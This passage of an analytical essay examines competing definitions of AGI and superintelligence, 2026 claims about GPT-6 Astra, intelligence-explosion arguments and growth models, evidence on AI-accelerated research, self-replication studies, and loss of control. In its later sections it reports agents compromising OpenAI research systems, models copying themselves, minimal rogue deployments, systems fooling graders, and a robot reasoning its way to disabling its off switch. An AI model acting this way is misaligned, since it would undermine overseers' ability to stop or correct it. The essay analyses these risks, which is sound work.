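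The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations. In a similar survey in 2022, the dates were 2060 and 2164. These dates are now mainly of historical interest because the forecasts predate most of the advances of 2025 and 2026.

The 69-year gap is hard to defend. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation too. Any extra work needed to combine the tasks is itself a task. Grace and colleagues couldn't say what caused the gap. The word "task" may have made researchers think of short exercises like those in benchmarks, while "occupation" may have made them think of a surgeon's whole working life. The occupation group had also answered questions about particular jobs beforehand, which may have reminded them of the hardest parts.

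A journalist could have accurately reported either that AI researchers expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2047 or that they expected this to take until the next century. The researchers came from the same population and were surveyed at the same time, so the difference between the two forecasts had little to do with evidence about AI.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

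*OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Brockman based his claim on a definition of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as outperforming humans at *most* economically valuable work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, describes an older OpenAI definition as covering *all* such work. Astra has no body and can't do physical work such as mending a roof, so it clearly fails the "all" definition. Deciding whether it meets the "most" definition would require listing the work and comparing Astra's results with those of humans.

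"Generally smarter than humans" is even harder to apply. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age: "Which humans? Smarter at what?" She also asked what tools and memory the system could use. Brockman's claim is quite plausible by the average standard, since few people could match Astra across mathematics, programming and biology, but much harder to believe by the champion standard. He didn't specify which he meant.

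Three days later, Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", without defining the term. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had supplied the chips used to train Astra and invested $30 billion in OpenAI. His financial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false.

Huang could have cited Nvidia's own standard. According to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), the company had defined AGI as a system that scores in the top tier on professional certifications and standardised tests across a range of fields. As with other tests designed for people, a model might pass these and still be unable to do the related jobs.

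Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he believed an AI could run a $1 billion company, though not Nvidia. According to R&D World, he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "0%". He was therefore using a low standard in March, and he conceded that the machines would fail a version of the team standard, because people built Nvidia together. In August, according to TechSpot, he called the AGI milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. A machine that counts as AGI only for certain tasks isn't general in the usual sense.

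### The objections

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long criticised AI companies' claims, accepted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model was impressive. He was pleased to see Astra write itself compact symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar games, because he had argued for years that AI needed such models of the world. But he said that success on ARC-AGI-3 didn't prove that Astra was an AGI. He thought the key question was how robust the ability was. He suspected that Astra would do best where a computer could check the answers and would often fail at open-ended work in the real world.

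Other scores give his suspicion some support. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath but only 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which tests complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles real office work. 吴 concludes that Astra approaches or exceeds people when the rules are clear, but often fails when a process is long and the goal is vague. The scores are uneven, but a score of 41.4% doesn't by itself show that Astra is worse than people, who might score 30% or 95% on the same test.

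Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive capabilities. He was confident it would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He said ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of intelligence, and he doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because AGI is supposed to be general.

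ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and said it was "not claiming" that Astra met this definition. Its comparison with people was narrower than the headlines suggested. About 500 members of the public tried the games. On most levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median for people who completed the level, and on average it used about half as many. Astra therefore learned faster than a typical successful player with no special experience, but this doesn't show that it would beat the best players.

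ARC Prize's definition also leaves open what "efficiently" measures. Astra used fewer actions than people, so it was more efficient if the word means learning from little experience. If the word refers to cost, people did much better. Participants received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, while each of Astra's runs through the private set of games cost tens of thousands of dollars.

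Using a looser definition, the consultancy Forrester says plainly that Astra is AGI. In August 2025 it had defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools, and had divided it into four stages. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that Astra has reached the lowest stage. During one test Astra wrote its own software to solve unfamiliar games, which counts as building tools. The case for learning is weaker, because whatever Astra learns disappears when the session ends. However, this stage only requires a system to work in one domain under close supervision.

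| Source | Standard for AGI | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman | Generally smarter than humans | Probably AGI, but readers can decide |
| Huang | None given in his post | AGI |
| Forrester | Learns, collaborates and builds tools, at the lowest of four stages | AGI, but only just |
| ARC Prize | Acquires any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can | Progress, with no claim of AGI |
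| Walsh | Matches all human cognitive capabilities | Almost certainly not AGI |

### The claim that AGI had already arrived

In February 2026, months before Astra, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in a comment in *Nature* that current AI systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but say we can still recognise clear cases. People are generally intelligent, for example, and a pocket calculator isn't.

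Chen and colleagues' main argument is that fairness requires us to judge machines' intelligence as we judge other people's. We can't look inside people's heads, so we go by how they talk and solve problems. By that standard, Chen and colleagues say, the best models have already shown more than we ask of a person. They reject extra requirements for the same reason. A system that answers questions only when asked can still be intelligent, like the Oracle of Delphi, and the physicist Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

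Chen and colleagues compare a machine with one person, while Walsh compares it with the whole species. No individual has all human cognitive capabilities. A brilliant lawyer may be unable to read music or do long division, but we don't conclude that the lawyer lacks general intelligence. Chen and colleagues have a strong case if one person's range of abilities is enough for AGI, but their evidence falls well short if AGI requires everything that any human mind can do.

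However, Walsh's eight-year-old is relevant to both standards, because failing at a task nearly every child can do is different from failing at one only some people can do.

The philosopher Daniel Story objected in the Daily Nous discussion that Chen and colleagues change their standard. They define AGI by what humans can do, but when critics mention tasks that involve movement, Chen and colleagues call requiring those tasks a bias in favour of humans. The objection is correct, but they could meet it by excluding movement from their definition at the start, as Hendrycks and colleagues do with physical abilities. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* comment, makes the related complaint that they slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence".

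Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, objected to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. A machine could pass any typed test by looking up its replies in an enormous table that lists a good reply to every possible conversation, but nobody would call the machine intelligent. He also argued that it's reasonable to use different evidence for people and machines. In a grocer's shop, a quick look is enough to identify an apple, but you would look more carefully if you knew that someone had stocked the shelves with convincing fakes.

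The table shows that giving good answers is different from being intelligent, at least as most people use the words. It doesn't show that current models are like the table. No real machine could store a reply to every conversation, so a model has to produce good answers to many questions its developers never prepared for. A real company would struggle to fake evidence of this ability, though the table's designers could.

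### Facts and words

The philosopher David Chalmers suggested a useful test in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). The two sides stop using the disputed word, and if they no longer disagree, the dispute was about the word.

Brockman could accept that Astra fails at some things an eight-year-old finds easy, and Walsh could accept that it has a broader range of skills than any one adult. Even if they agreed about everything Astra can do, they would still disagree about whether to call it an AGI, because "generally smarter than humans" allows exceptions and "all human cognitive capabilities" doesn't. But Walsh's bet about the eight-year-old doesn't depend on what "AGI" means. Someone could settle it by giving Astra and a group of children the same simple tasks.

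Marcus's doubt about robustness is also factual, and it matters more. Researchers could give Astra and a sample of professionals the same month of open-ended work, let both use their normal tools, and have judges compare the results without knowing who produced them. If Astra did as well as the professionals, Marcus would have been wrong about its limits, whatever he thought of the label. Forrester quotes his complaint that Huang offered "no evidence and no definitions". That complaint is also fair, because without a definition nobody can tell what evidence would count against Huang's claim.

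Forrester's disagreement with Marcus is mostly about terminology. Forrester points out that Marcus helped develop the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, then shifted attention to ten tasks from a bet he had made about AI, including making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Hardly anyone could do that, so it would be a poor test of whether a machine matches a well-educated adult, though it is a reasonable test of whether one matches the best scientists. Marcus and Forrester could both use "AGI" for the lower standard and "superintelligence" for something above the higher one without changing their minds about Astra.

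ARC Prize and the four academics disagree about whether learning quickly is part of intelligence. Chen and colleagues say that a chess master who took ten years to learn is just as good a player as one who took a year. ARC Prize's definition allows that, but it still makes the one who took ten years less intelligent. The two sides could agree on how much data every model needs and still disagree about this. Which definition is better depends on its purpose. An employer who wants someone to play chess tomorrow can ignore how long the training took, but learning speed matters if the employer expects the job to change every month.

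At least part of Maudlin's objection would remain if nobody used the word "intelligent". He could still disagree with Chen and colleagues about whether a model's good answers show that it will also answer questions unlike any it has seen well. Researchers could settle that by giving the model such questions.

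## Does rapid self-improvement or self-copying follow from the definitions?

The usual definitions of superintelligence don't imply that it would rapidly improve itself or that it could copy itself, although there are good reasons to expect both from some machines. A well-known argument makes rapid self-improvement look like a consequence of the definition. If a machine is better than people at everything, it must be better at designing AI, so it can design a better machine, which can design a better one still. Many people also assume that a superintelligence could copy itself.

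### Good's argument

The argument is more than sixty years old. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned in four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
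3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first step is true by definition, the second is hard to dispute, and the third nearly follows. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a machine that far surpasses them at design should be able to improve on their work. But Good compares the machine with one person at a time, and no one person designs a modern AI system. If 2,000 engineers build a machine that is a better engineer than any one of them, it meets the champion standard, but the 2,000 working together might still design a better successor than it could.

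Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI supports the third step better than Good's does, because it requires an ASI to outperform large groups of experts. Bostrom's "virtually all domains" allows exceptions, and machine design could be one of them. Definitions of AGI based on the median person hardly support the third step, since the median person can't design a computer chip or a training method.

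The fourth step needs a good deal that no definition supplies.

| What an intelligence explosion needs | Does Good's definition supply it? |
|---|---|
| A machine better than any person at designing machines | Yes |
| Better designs for it to find | No |
| Improvements large enough to make up for the growing difficulty of the next ones | No |
| Chips, energy and experiments that keep up | No |
| A decision to use the machine for this work | No |

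The last requirement may not be met, since a laboratory could own an ultraintelligent machine and use it only to study cancer. In a 1959 report, Good made this decision explicit by writing that people could put such a machine "to work" on designing a better one. People can also interrupt the work. In July 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement-learning training on its latest models for two weeks after finding that AI agents had compromised its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

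Some bills include self-modification in the definition, so it doesn't have to be inferred. S. 2938, for example, requires that a system can potentially modify itself. Rapid self-improvement still doesn't follow from that definition, because a program can change one of its own settings without getting any better.

Good's most quoted sentence describes the first ultraintelligent machine as the last invention people need ever make. The sentence ends there in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, but the version in Scientific American adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to explain how people can control it. Good therefore treated docility as a separate property that an ultraintelligent machine might lack, and didn't think his definition settled whether people could control the machine.

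### Chalmers's version

In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers gave a more careful version of Good's argument. He called any AI with greater than human intelligence "AI+", and a vastly more intelligent one "AI++". He argued that AI would lead to AI+, and AI+ to AI++, unless something prevented it, such as a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop. These exceptions cover several of the conditions that Good left out.

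The main support for the last step is what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, 50 generations produce a machine about 117 times as intelligent as the first, assuming for now that such a ratio is meaningful.

Chalmers thought denying this thesis might be the most promising way to resist his argument. A 10% increase in intelligence might lead to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The improvements would never stop, but no machine would ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the one before the 10% increase. There might also be an upper limit to intelligence, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers.

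The numbers in this example depend on a scale of intelligence, but the evidence about whether abilities form one quantity is mixed. Chalmers's answer, as Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) explains, is that his argument needs only some capacity that amplifies itself and is correlated with other capacities we care about.

Skill at writing AI software could be such a capacity. If programs with more of this skill create successors with still more of it, the skill could rise very quickly even if "general intelligence" were a meaningless phrase. LeCun's doubts about generality therefore don't count against this version of the argument.

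But without general intelligence, the outcome depends more on whether skill at AI research correlates with other abilities. If it brings skill at medicine and politics with it, the result is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. In what Epoch AI calls the contingent world, where abilities are separate and developers have to train each one, the result might be a machine that is extremely good at designing AI and mediocre at everything else. In that case, an intelligence explosion would have happened, but there would be no superintelligence until someone used that machine to build one.

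### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticizes the argument. He takes the hypothesis to be that the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate, and that this will cause a break in human history. He mainly doubts that the growth could keep accelerating for long enough to cause such a break, and gives five reasons.

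One objection is that sustained accelerating growth is rare, so anyone who predicts it needs unusually strong evidence. This is a fair reply to Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, but it has less force against someone who predicts only a few years of accelerating growth. Genewein and colleagues, who cite Thorstad, agree that sustained accelerating growth is a strong assumption. They expect obstacles to eventually slow growth into an S-shaped curve, but say that nobody knows when.

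Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. The usual example is Moore's law, the long-running trend for computer chips to become exponentially more powerful. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, quoted by Genewein and colleagues, estimate that keeping up that trend takes about 18 times as many researchers now as it did in the 1970s.

Genewein and colleagues reply that the 18-fold increase took decades because people take years to train. A company with an artificial researcher could run about 20 times as many copies within hours by taking chips away from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. This reply shows that a company could make up for half a century of rising difficulty once, at least in the thinking part of research, but not that it could do so repeatedly. The copies would also still have to run experiments.

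Thorstad's third objection is that one slow part of a process can hold back the rest. Suppose thinking takes up 90% of the time on a research project and waiting for experiments takes up 10%. If machines did the thinking instantly, the project would still take a tenth of the original time. A tenfold speedup would change the world, but it would be a single jump rather than an explosion. His fourth objection is that chips and energy are subject to physical limits.

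His last objection is that enormous increases in computing power have often produced modest improvements in results. Computers grew exponentially faster for decades, while chess ratings and weather forecast accuracy rose at a roughly steady pace. If intelligence behaves like a chess rating, each doubling of computing power would raise it by about the same amount.

That would rule out exponential growth in intelligence from exponential growth in computing. It wouldn't rule out acceleration, because the doublings might come faster. A machine that gained 50 points from one doubling in one year, and 100 points from two doublings the next, would be improving faster in the second year. Whether improvement speeds up or slows down therefore depends on whether each doubling takes less or more time than the one before.

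### A model of the doublings

A simple model shows what this depends on. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed number of chips. The software does all the research on improving itself, and its proportional growth rate (so many per cent a month) is:

growth rate of S = c × S^(a − b)

The constant c sets the initial pace, a is the return to research effort, and b is the rate at which research gets harder. When S doubles, the software can do twice as much research, which alone would multiply the growth rate by 2^a. But each doubling also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^b. Growth therefore speeds up if a is larger than b and slows down if a is smaller.

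Suppose b is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. If a is 1.2, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 13% less time. If a is 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last.

| Return to effort (a) | Each doubling takes | First 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | First 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% less time | 35 months | 43 months |
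| 1.0 | The same time | 60 months | 120 months |
| 0.7 | 23% more time | 15 years | 136 years |

In the first row, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into 6 / (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months, when the model gives an infinite value for S. This is called hyperbolic growth, and the infinity is the original "singularity". Some physical limit would stop any real machine from reaching it, so the model has to be wrong well before month 46, though it can still be roughly right about the first few years.

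In the last row, software that improves more and more slowly still becomes a thousand times better in 15 years. Good's prediction that machines would leave people far behind could therefore come true without an explosion. Whether an explosion happens mainly affects how long people would have to prepare.

Researchers can estimate the ratio of a to b from history, because over a long period of steady growth it equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort doubles every 12 months and software every 10, the ratio is 1.2. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared these rates in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, using data from several areas of computer science. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts the ratio above 1. In a follow-up, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range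 from 0.4 to 3.6. That range includes every row of the table, so the estimates favour acceleration but don't establish it.

The exact number matters less than the fact that, in the past, researchers gained computing power for experiments every year as well as colleagues. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a model in which research labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important. In that model, the speed of progress grows with the square root of labour if computing power stays the same, so four times the labour makes progress only twice as fast.

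In the growth model, this assumption would halve the return to effort if the supply of chips for experiments stayed fixed. An a of 1.2 would become 0.6, and each doubling would take 32% longer than the last instead of 13% less. Progress would then slow down instead of exploding, even if the estimate for the past were accurate. But better software may also mean that experiments need fewer chips, for example by getting the same information from a smaller test. In this example, the true figure for a self-improving machine is probably between 0.6 and 1.2, a range that includes the threshold of 1.

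### Chips, experiments and telling better from worse

Genewein and colleagues describe three ways AI could help improve AI. It could write better code and design better chips. It could produce material, such as proofs and worked solutions, that later models learn from. It could also divide work among specialised agents and use the time saved to make further improvements.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from games it played against itself, using a design that people had fixed, and became better than any person at chess, shogi and Go. It can't do anything else, so a system can improve itself to a superhuman level without being generally intelligent, let alone superintelligent. Nor does being superintelligent guarantee that a system will improve itself.

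AlphaZero could measure its progress because the rules of chess determine who has won. A system that tries to improve its own legal advice has no comparable rules. It needs some other way to tell better advice from worse, and if its judgement is poor, it may train its successor to repeat its mistakes. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. The problem could get worse as machines improve, because people are less able to check work that is better than their own. Good's argument depends on the unstated assumption that the problem can be solved, because nobody can reliably build a better machine without being able to recognise one.

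Progress also depends on hardware and spending, not just software. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Their combined growth is about 11-fold a year, which the paper rounds down to 10. Cheaper hardware and higher spending account for a factor of 3.75, more than algorithms do. A machine that took over all software research would still need someone to build the factories and pay for the chips.

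A faster machine doesn't necessarily speed up everything its research depends on. Chemical reactions take time, and even a purely digital researcher has to wait for the results of a large training run. Developers could also run out of good human writing to train on within the decade, although models may be able to produce useful material themselves.

A more speculative obstacle is that models trained on human writing may only recombine human concepts. Genewein and colleagues think a model trained only on science from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. That is probably true, but any person living then would also have been very unlikely to do so. People got there over centuries by making new observations and building on one another's work, and machines might do something similar at their own speed.

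Genewein and colleagues don't know which of these obstacles will turn out to be serious. They consider rapid growth, an early plateau and anything in between to be possible. This counts against the view that an explosion follows from the meaning of "superintelligence", because if it did, we could settle the question without measuring anything.

### The evidence so far

From August to October 2026, staff of the AI evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main result, that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

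The estimate depends on the method. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. "Twice as fast" also refers to distances on the index, which depend on the assumed shape of its curve.

Outsiders can't assess most of METR's other evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

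If the estimate is right, the effect on researchers must be much larger than a factor of two. Cotra works backwards from the result:

1. Capabilities depend on better methods and on more computing power. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. If labour and experiments are equally important, and AI speeds up only the labour, the labour must be faster by the square of that number, or about four to nine times.
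3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the figure has to be higher still, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff say informally that they get about 12 times as much done. The agreement with the figure of ten, which Cotra describes as very uncertain, is some evidence for it, though not very strong, because people often misjudge their own productivity. A tenfold speed-up also differs from a team ten times as large. Cotra compares it to researchers having ten days for each day that passes in the outside world.

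Cotra points out that simple extrapolation, with compounding acceleration, leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) But a single jump in speed and the start of an explosion would look much the same for the first year. In the growth model with an a of 1.2, software has to double five times before its growth rate doubles. A company that hands a large share of its work to AI for the first time could double its pace once, whatever the value of a, and then slow down. A second doubling of the pace, without a matching increase in chips or staff, would be much better evidence of compounding.

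OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for what AI can do without help. It estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks people gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running finished models. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's figures up to July show that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention.

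If agents instantly completed 46% of a project's equally long tasks and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would take 54% of the original time, making it about 1.9 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require agents to save 90% of the time. The real effect could be larger, because agents can also speed up tasks they don't finish alone, or smaller, because people give agents the tasks that suit them. Either way, OpenAI's agents are contributing to their own improvement while still failing at about half of these tasks. So the process can begin without Good's machine, which surpasses everyone at everything.

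### Copying

Self-copying is different from self-improvement, because a perfect copy is no better than the original. It is also less closely connected with intelligence. Simple computer worms have copied themselves from machine to machine since the 1980s, while even the most intelligent person can't make a copy of themselves. Having children isn't copying in this sense, because a child starts with none of its parents' knowledge.

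Bostrom's definition includes biological minds, so it doesn't imply that a superintelligence can be copied. If genetic selection produced a person who greatly outperformed everyone else in virtually all domains, that person would be a superintelligence, but there would be only one of them. A well-organised network of people could also qualify, and duplicating it would mean finding and training another set of people. A simulation of a scanned brain could be copied immediately because it is software.

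Genewein and colleagues list several other advantages that machines have for the same reason. Software can move to a better computer, or stop for a century and resume where it left off. More computing power can make it think faster and hold more in its working memory. Identical systems can directly share what they learn, whereas people have to put it into words. None of these advantages depends on how intelligent the system is, and current chatbots have some of them.

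The number of copies a company can run depends on how many chips it has and how many each copy needs. A company with a million chips could run 100,000 copies of a system that needs 10 chips, but only ten copies of a system that needs 100,000, though the second system may be far more intelligent. The most capable systems could easily be the least numerous, at least at first.

The limit would probably loosen with time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a budget that covers ten copies today would cover 2,560 in four years. Public policy based on the assumption that a new system is too expensive to copy widely would therefore soon be outdated.

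A hundred thousand copies also aren't as useful as a hundred thousand different experts. If 100 people each have an independent 10% chance of making a mistake, the majority will almost never be wrong, but identical copies that approach a problem in the same way may all make the same mistake. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of near-identical models can gain from working together. Copies are most useful when a job divides into many separate parts, such as checking a million lines of code.

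Self-replication is more demanding than a company choosing to run copies of a system, because the system must make and run working copies of itself without human help. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the component skills. It found that the leading models of the time posed no credible threat of replicating themselves, but succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly. The best model had a more than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of the 20 when it faced only the hardest versions.

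Researchers at Fudan University had reported more dramatic results in December 2024. Two models that anyone could download made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. The two findings don't conflict, because making a copy under favourable conditions is much easier than finding new computers, paying for them and continuing to run on them. Both sets of models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

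More recently, METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents at AI companies plausibly had the ability to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without people's knowledge. METR did not test replication, and its conclusion covers only minimal deployments. But the agents were not superintelligent by any of the cognitive definitions. A model may be able to copy itself long before it exceeds all human intelligence, and a superintelligence that needs 100,000 chips might not have enough hardware to run a second copy.

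## Does loss of control follow from greater intelligence?

The chess program Stockfish can beat anyone alive, and anyone can stop it by closing its window. Many people who worry about superintelligence think that a machine which outperformed us at everything would be much harder to stop. Bostrom's definition doesn't mention control, so this is a prediction, and it needs support from outside the definition. ("Control" here means that people can correct, restrain or stop the system, though the bills use the word in several ways.)

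Getting from "outperforms people" to "people cannot control it" takes at least four steps.

| Step | What supports it | What could block it |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts on its own | Customers want machines that finish long projects without help | Developers could build systems that only answer questions or do limited jobs |
| Its aims conflict with people's | Intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims, and many aims give a reason to resist interference | Training could give it acceptable aims |
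| It can prevail in its actual surroundings | It plans better and thinks faster than its opponents | It might lack money, computers or access, or face other AI systems |
| Its design did not prevent this | Nobody can fully check what a large neural network will do | Limits on its software, permissions or chips |

A definition based on performance directly supports only part of the third step.

In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI argues that AI won't stop at the human level, that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, that these would very probably be the wrong goals, and that building such a machine would be lethally dangerous. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build one with anything like their current methods and understanding. The predicted outcome therefore depends on how people build the machine as well as on how intelligent it is. MIRI also thinks governments could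 still avert the catastrophe with aggressive enough policies.

### Whether it would act on its own

The main reason to expect a superintelligence to act on its own is commercial, because a machine that fixes your software is more useful than one that explains how to fix it. To finish a project that takes months, a system has to notice obstacles and get around them without a new request each time. A system that does this reliably behaves as if it has a goal, regardless of how it works internally.

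Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that superhuman ability doesn't have to take this form. He described a large collection of AI services, each of which does a limited job with a limited budget and then stops. For example, one service could draw up designs for a hospital, another could check them against the building code, and a third could estimate the costs, while a person chose among the designs. Some services could develop new ones. Together they might do everything a superintelligence could, although none of them would have a long-term aim.

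The usual reply is that people slow such a system down. If a project needs 400 decisions and a person takes a day over each, the project will take more than a year. A competitor who lets an agent make the decisions might finish in a week. This is a good reason to expect someone to build agents, but it concerns what companies want and doesn't show that a superintelligence has to be an agent.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, proposed a different design with several colleagues in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that developed theories to explain its observations and another that used those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. It would be designed to understand the world without trying to change it. It could also serve as a safeguard on other AI systems by estimating the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause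 serious harm. Software would block the action if that chance exceeded a set limit.

A user could undo much of this with a short program that repeatedly asked which action was most likely to achieve some goal and then carried out the answer. The combination would be an agent, even if the part that answered the questions had no goals. Bengio's design would therefore need rules about who could use it and for what. The design also wouldn't stop a rival laboratory from building an agent. But a machine that could answer every scientific question better than any scientist would meet much of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence even if it never acted in the world, so autonomous action doesn't follow from ability.

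### Whether its aims would conflict with ours

If the machine does pursue goals, Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* implies that we can't rely on its intelligence to make it realise that it ought to be good. The thesis holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. His famous example is a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, and would be extremely good at it if it were superintelligent.

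The orthogonality thesis is about which goals an intelligent AI could have, but people often use it as if it were about which goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* calls this a "switcheroo" that exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. Bostrom's original arguments are good evidence that intelligence doesn't guarantee humanlike motives. For example, he pointed out that an artificial mind need not share the concern for reputation or the resentment of free-riders that people have as members of a social species. But to know which goals are likely, we have to look at how developers train AI systems.

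Training gives some grounds for worry because developers reward behaviour, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. A system that aims to help its users and one that aims for high marks from its grader will both give helpful answers while the grader can spot bad ones, but they will behave differently once the grader can't. More intelligence could make this worse, because a more intelligent system can fool more graders, but it could also help, because the system would better understand what its developers meant. We can't infer from orthogonality which effect is larger.

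Bostrom's second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same things along the way, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping their goals unchanged. Even harmless-sounding goals could therefore lead to conflict. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". Such a robot would have a reason to stay switched on even if nobody had given it a survival instinct.

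Whether this reasoning works depends on how capable the robot is. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will switch the robot off before it brings the coffee. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds 99% of the time. If it has a 2% chance of breaking itself while disabling the switch, it succeeds only 98% of the time by doing so, and a robot that cares only about coffee should leave the switch alone. A more skilful robot with the same goal might have only a 0.1% chance of breaking itself. It would succeed 99.9% of the time by disabling the switch, which gives it a reason to resist.

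The robot no longer has a reason to disable its off switch if its aim is to fetch coffee unless someone tells it to stop, because stopping when told is part of that aim. The aim is easy to state, but it is much harder to be sure that training has produced it.

### The charge that "intelligence" has two meanings

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for disaster changes its subject halfway through. They reconstruct it like this:

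1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk for humanity.

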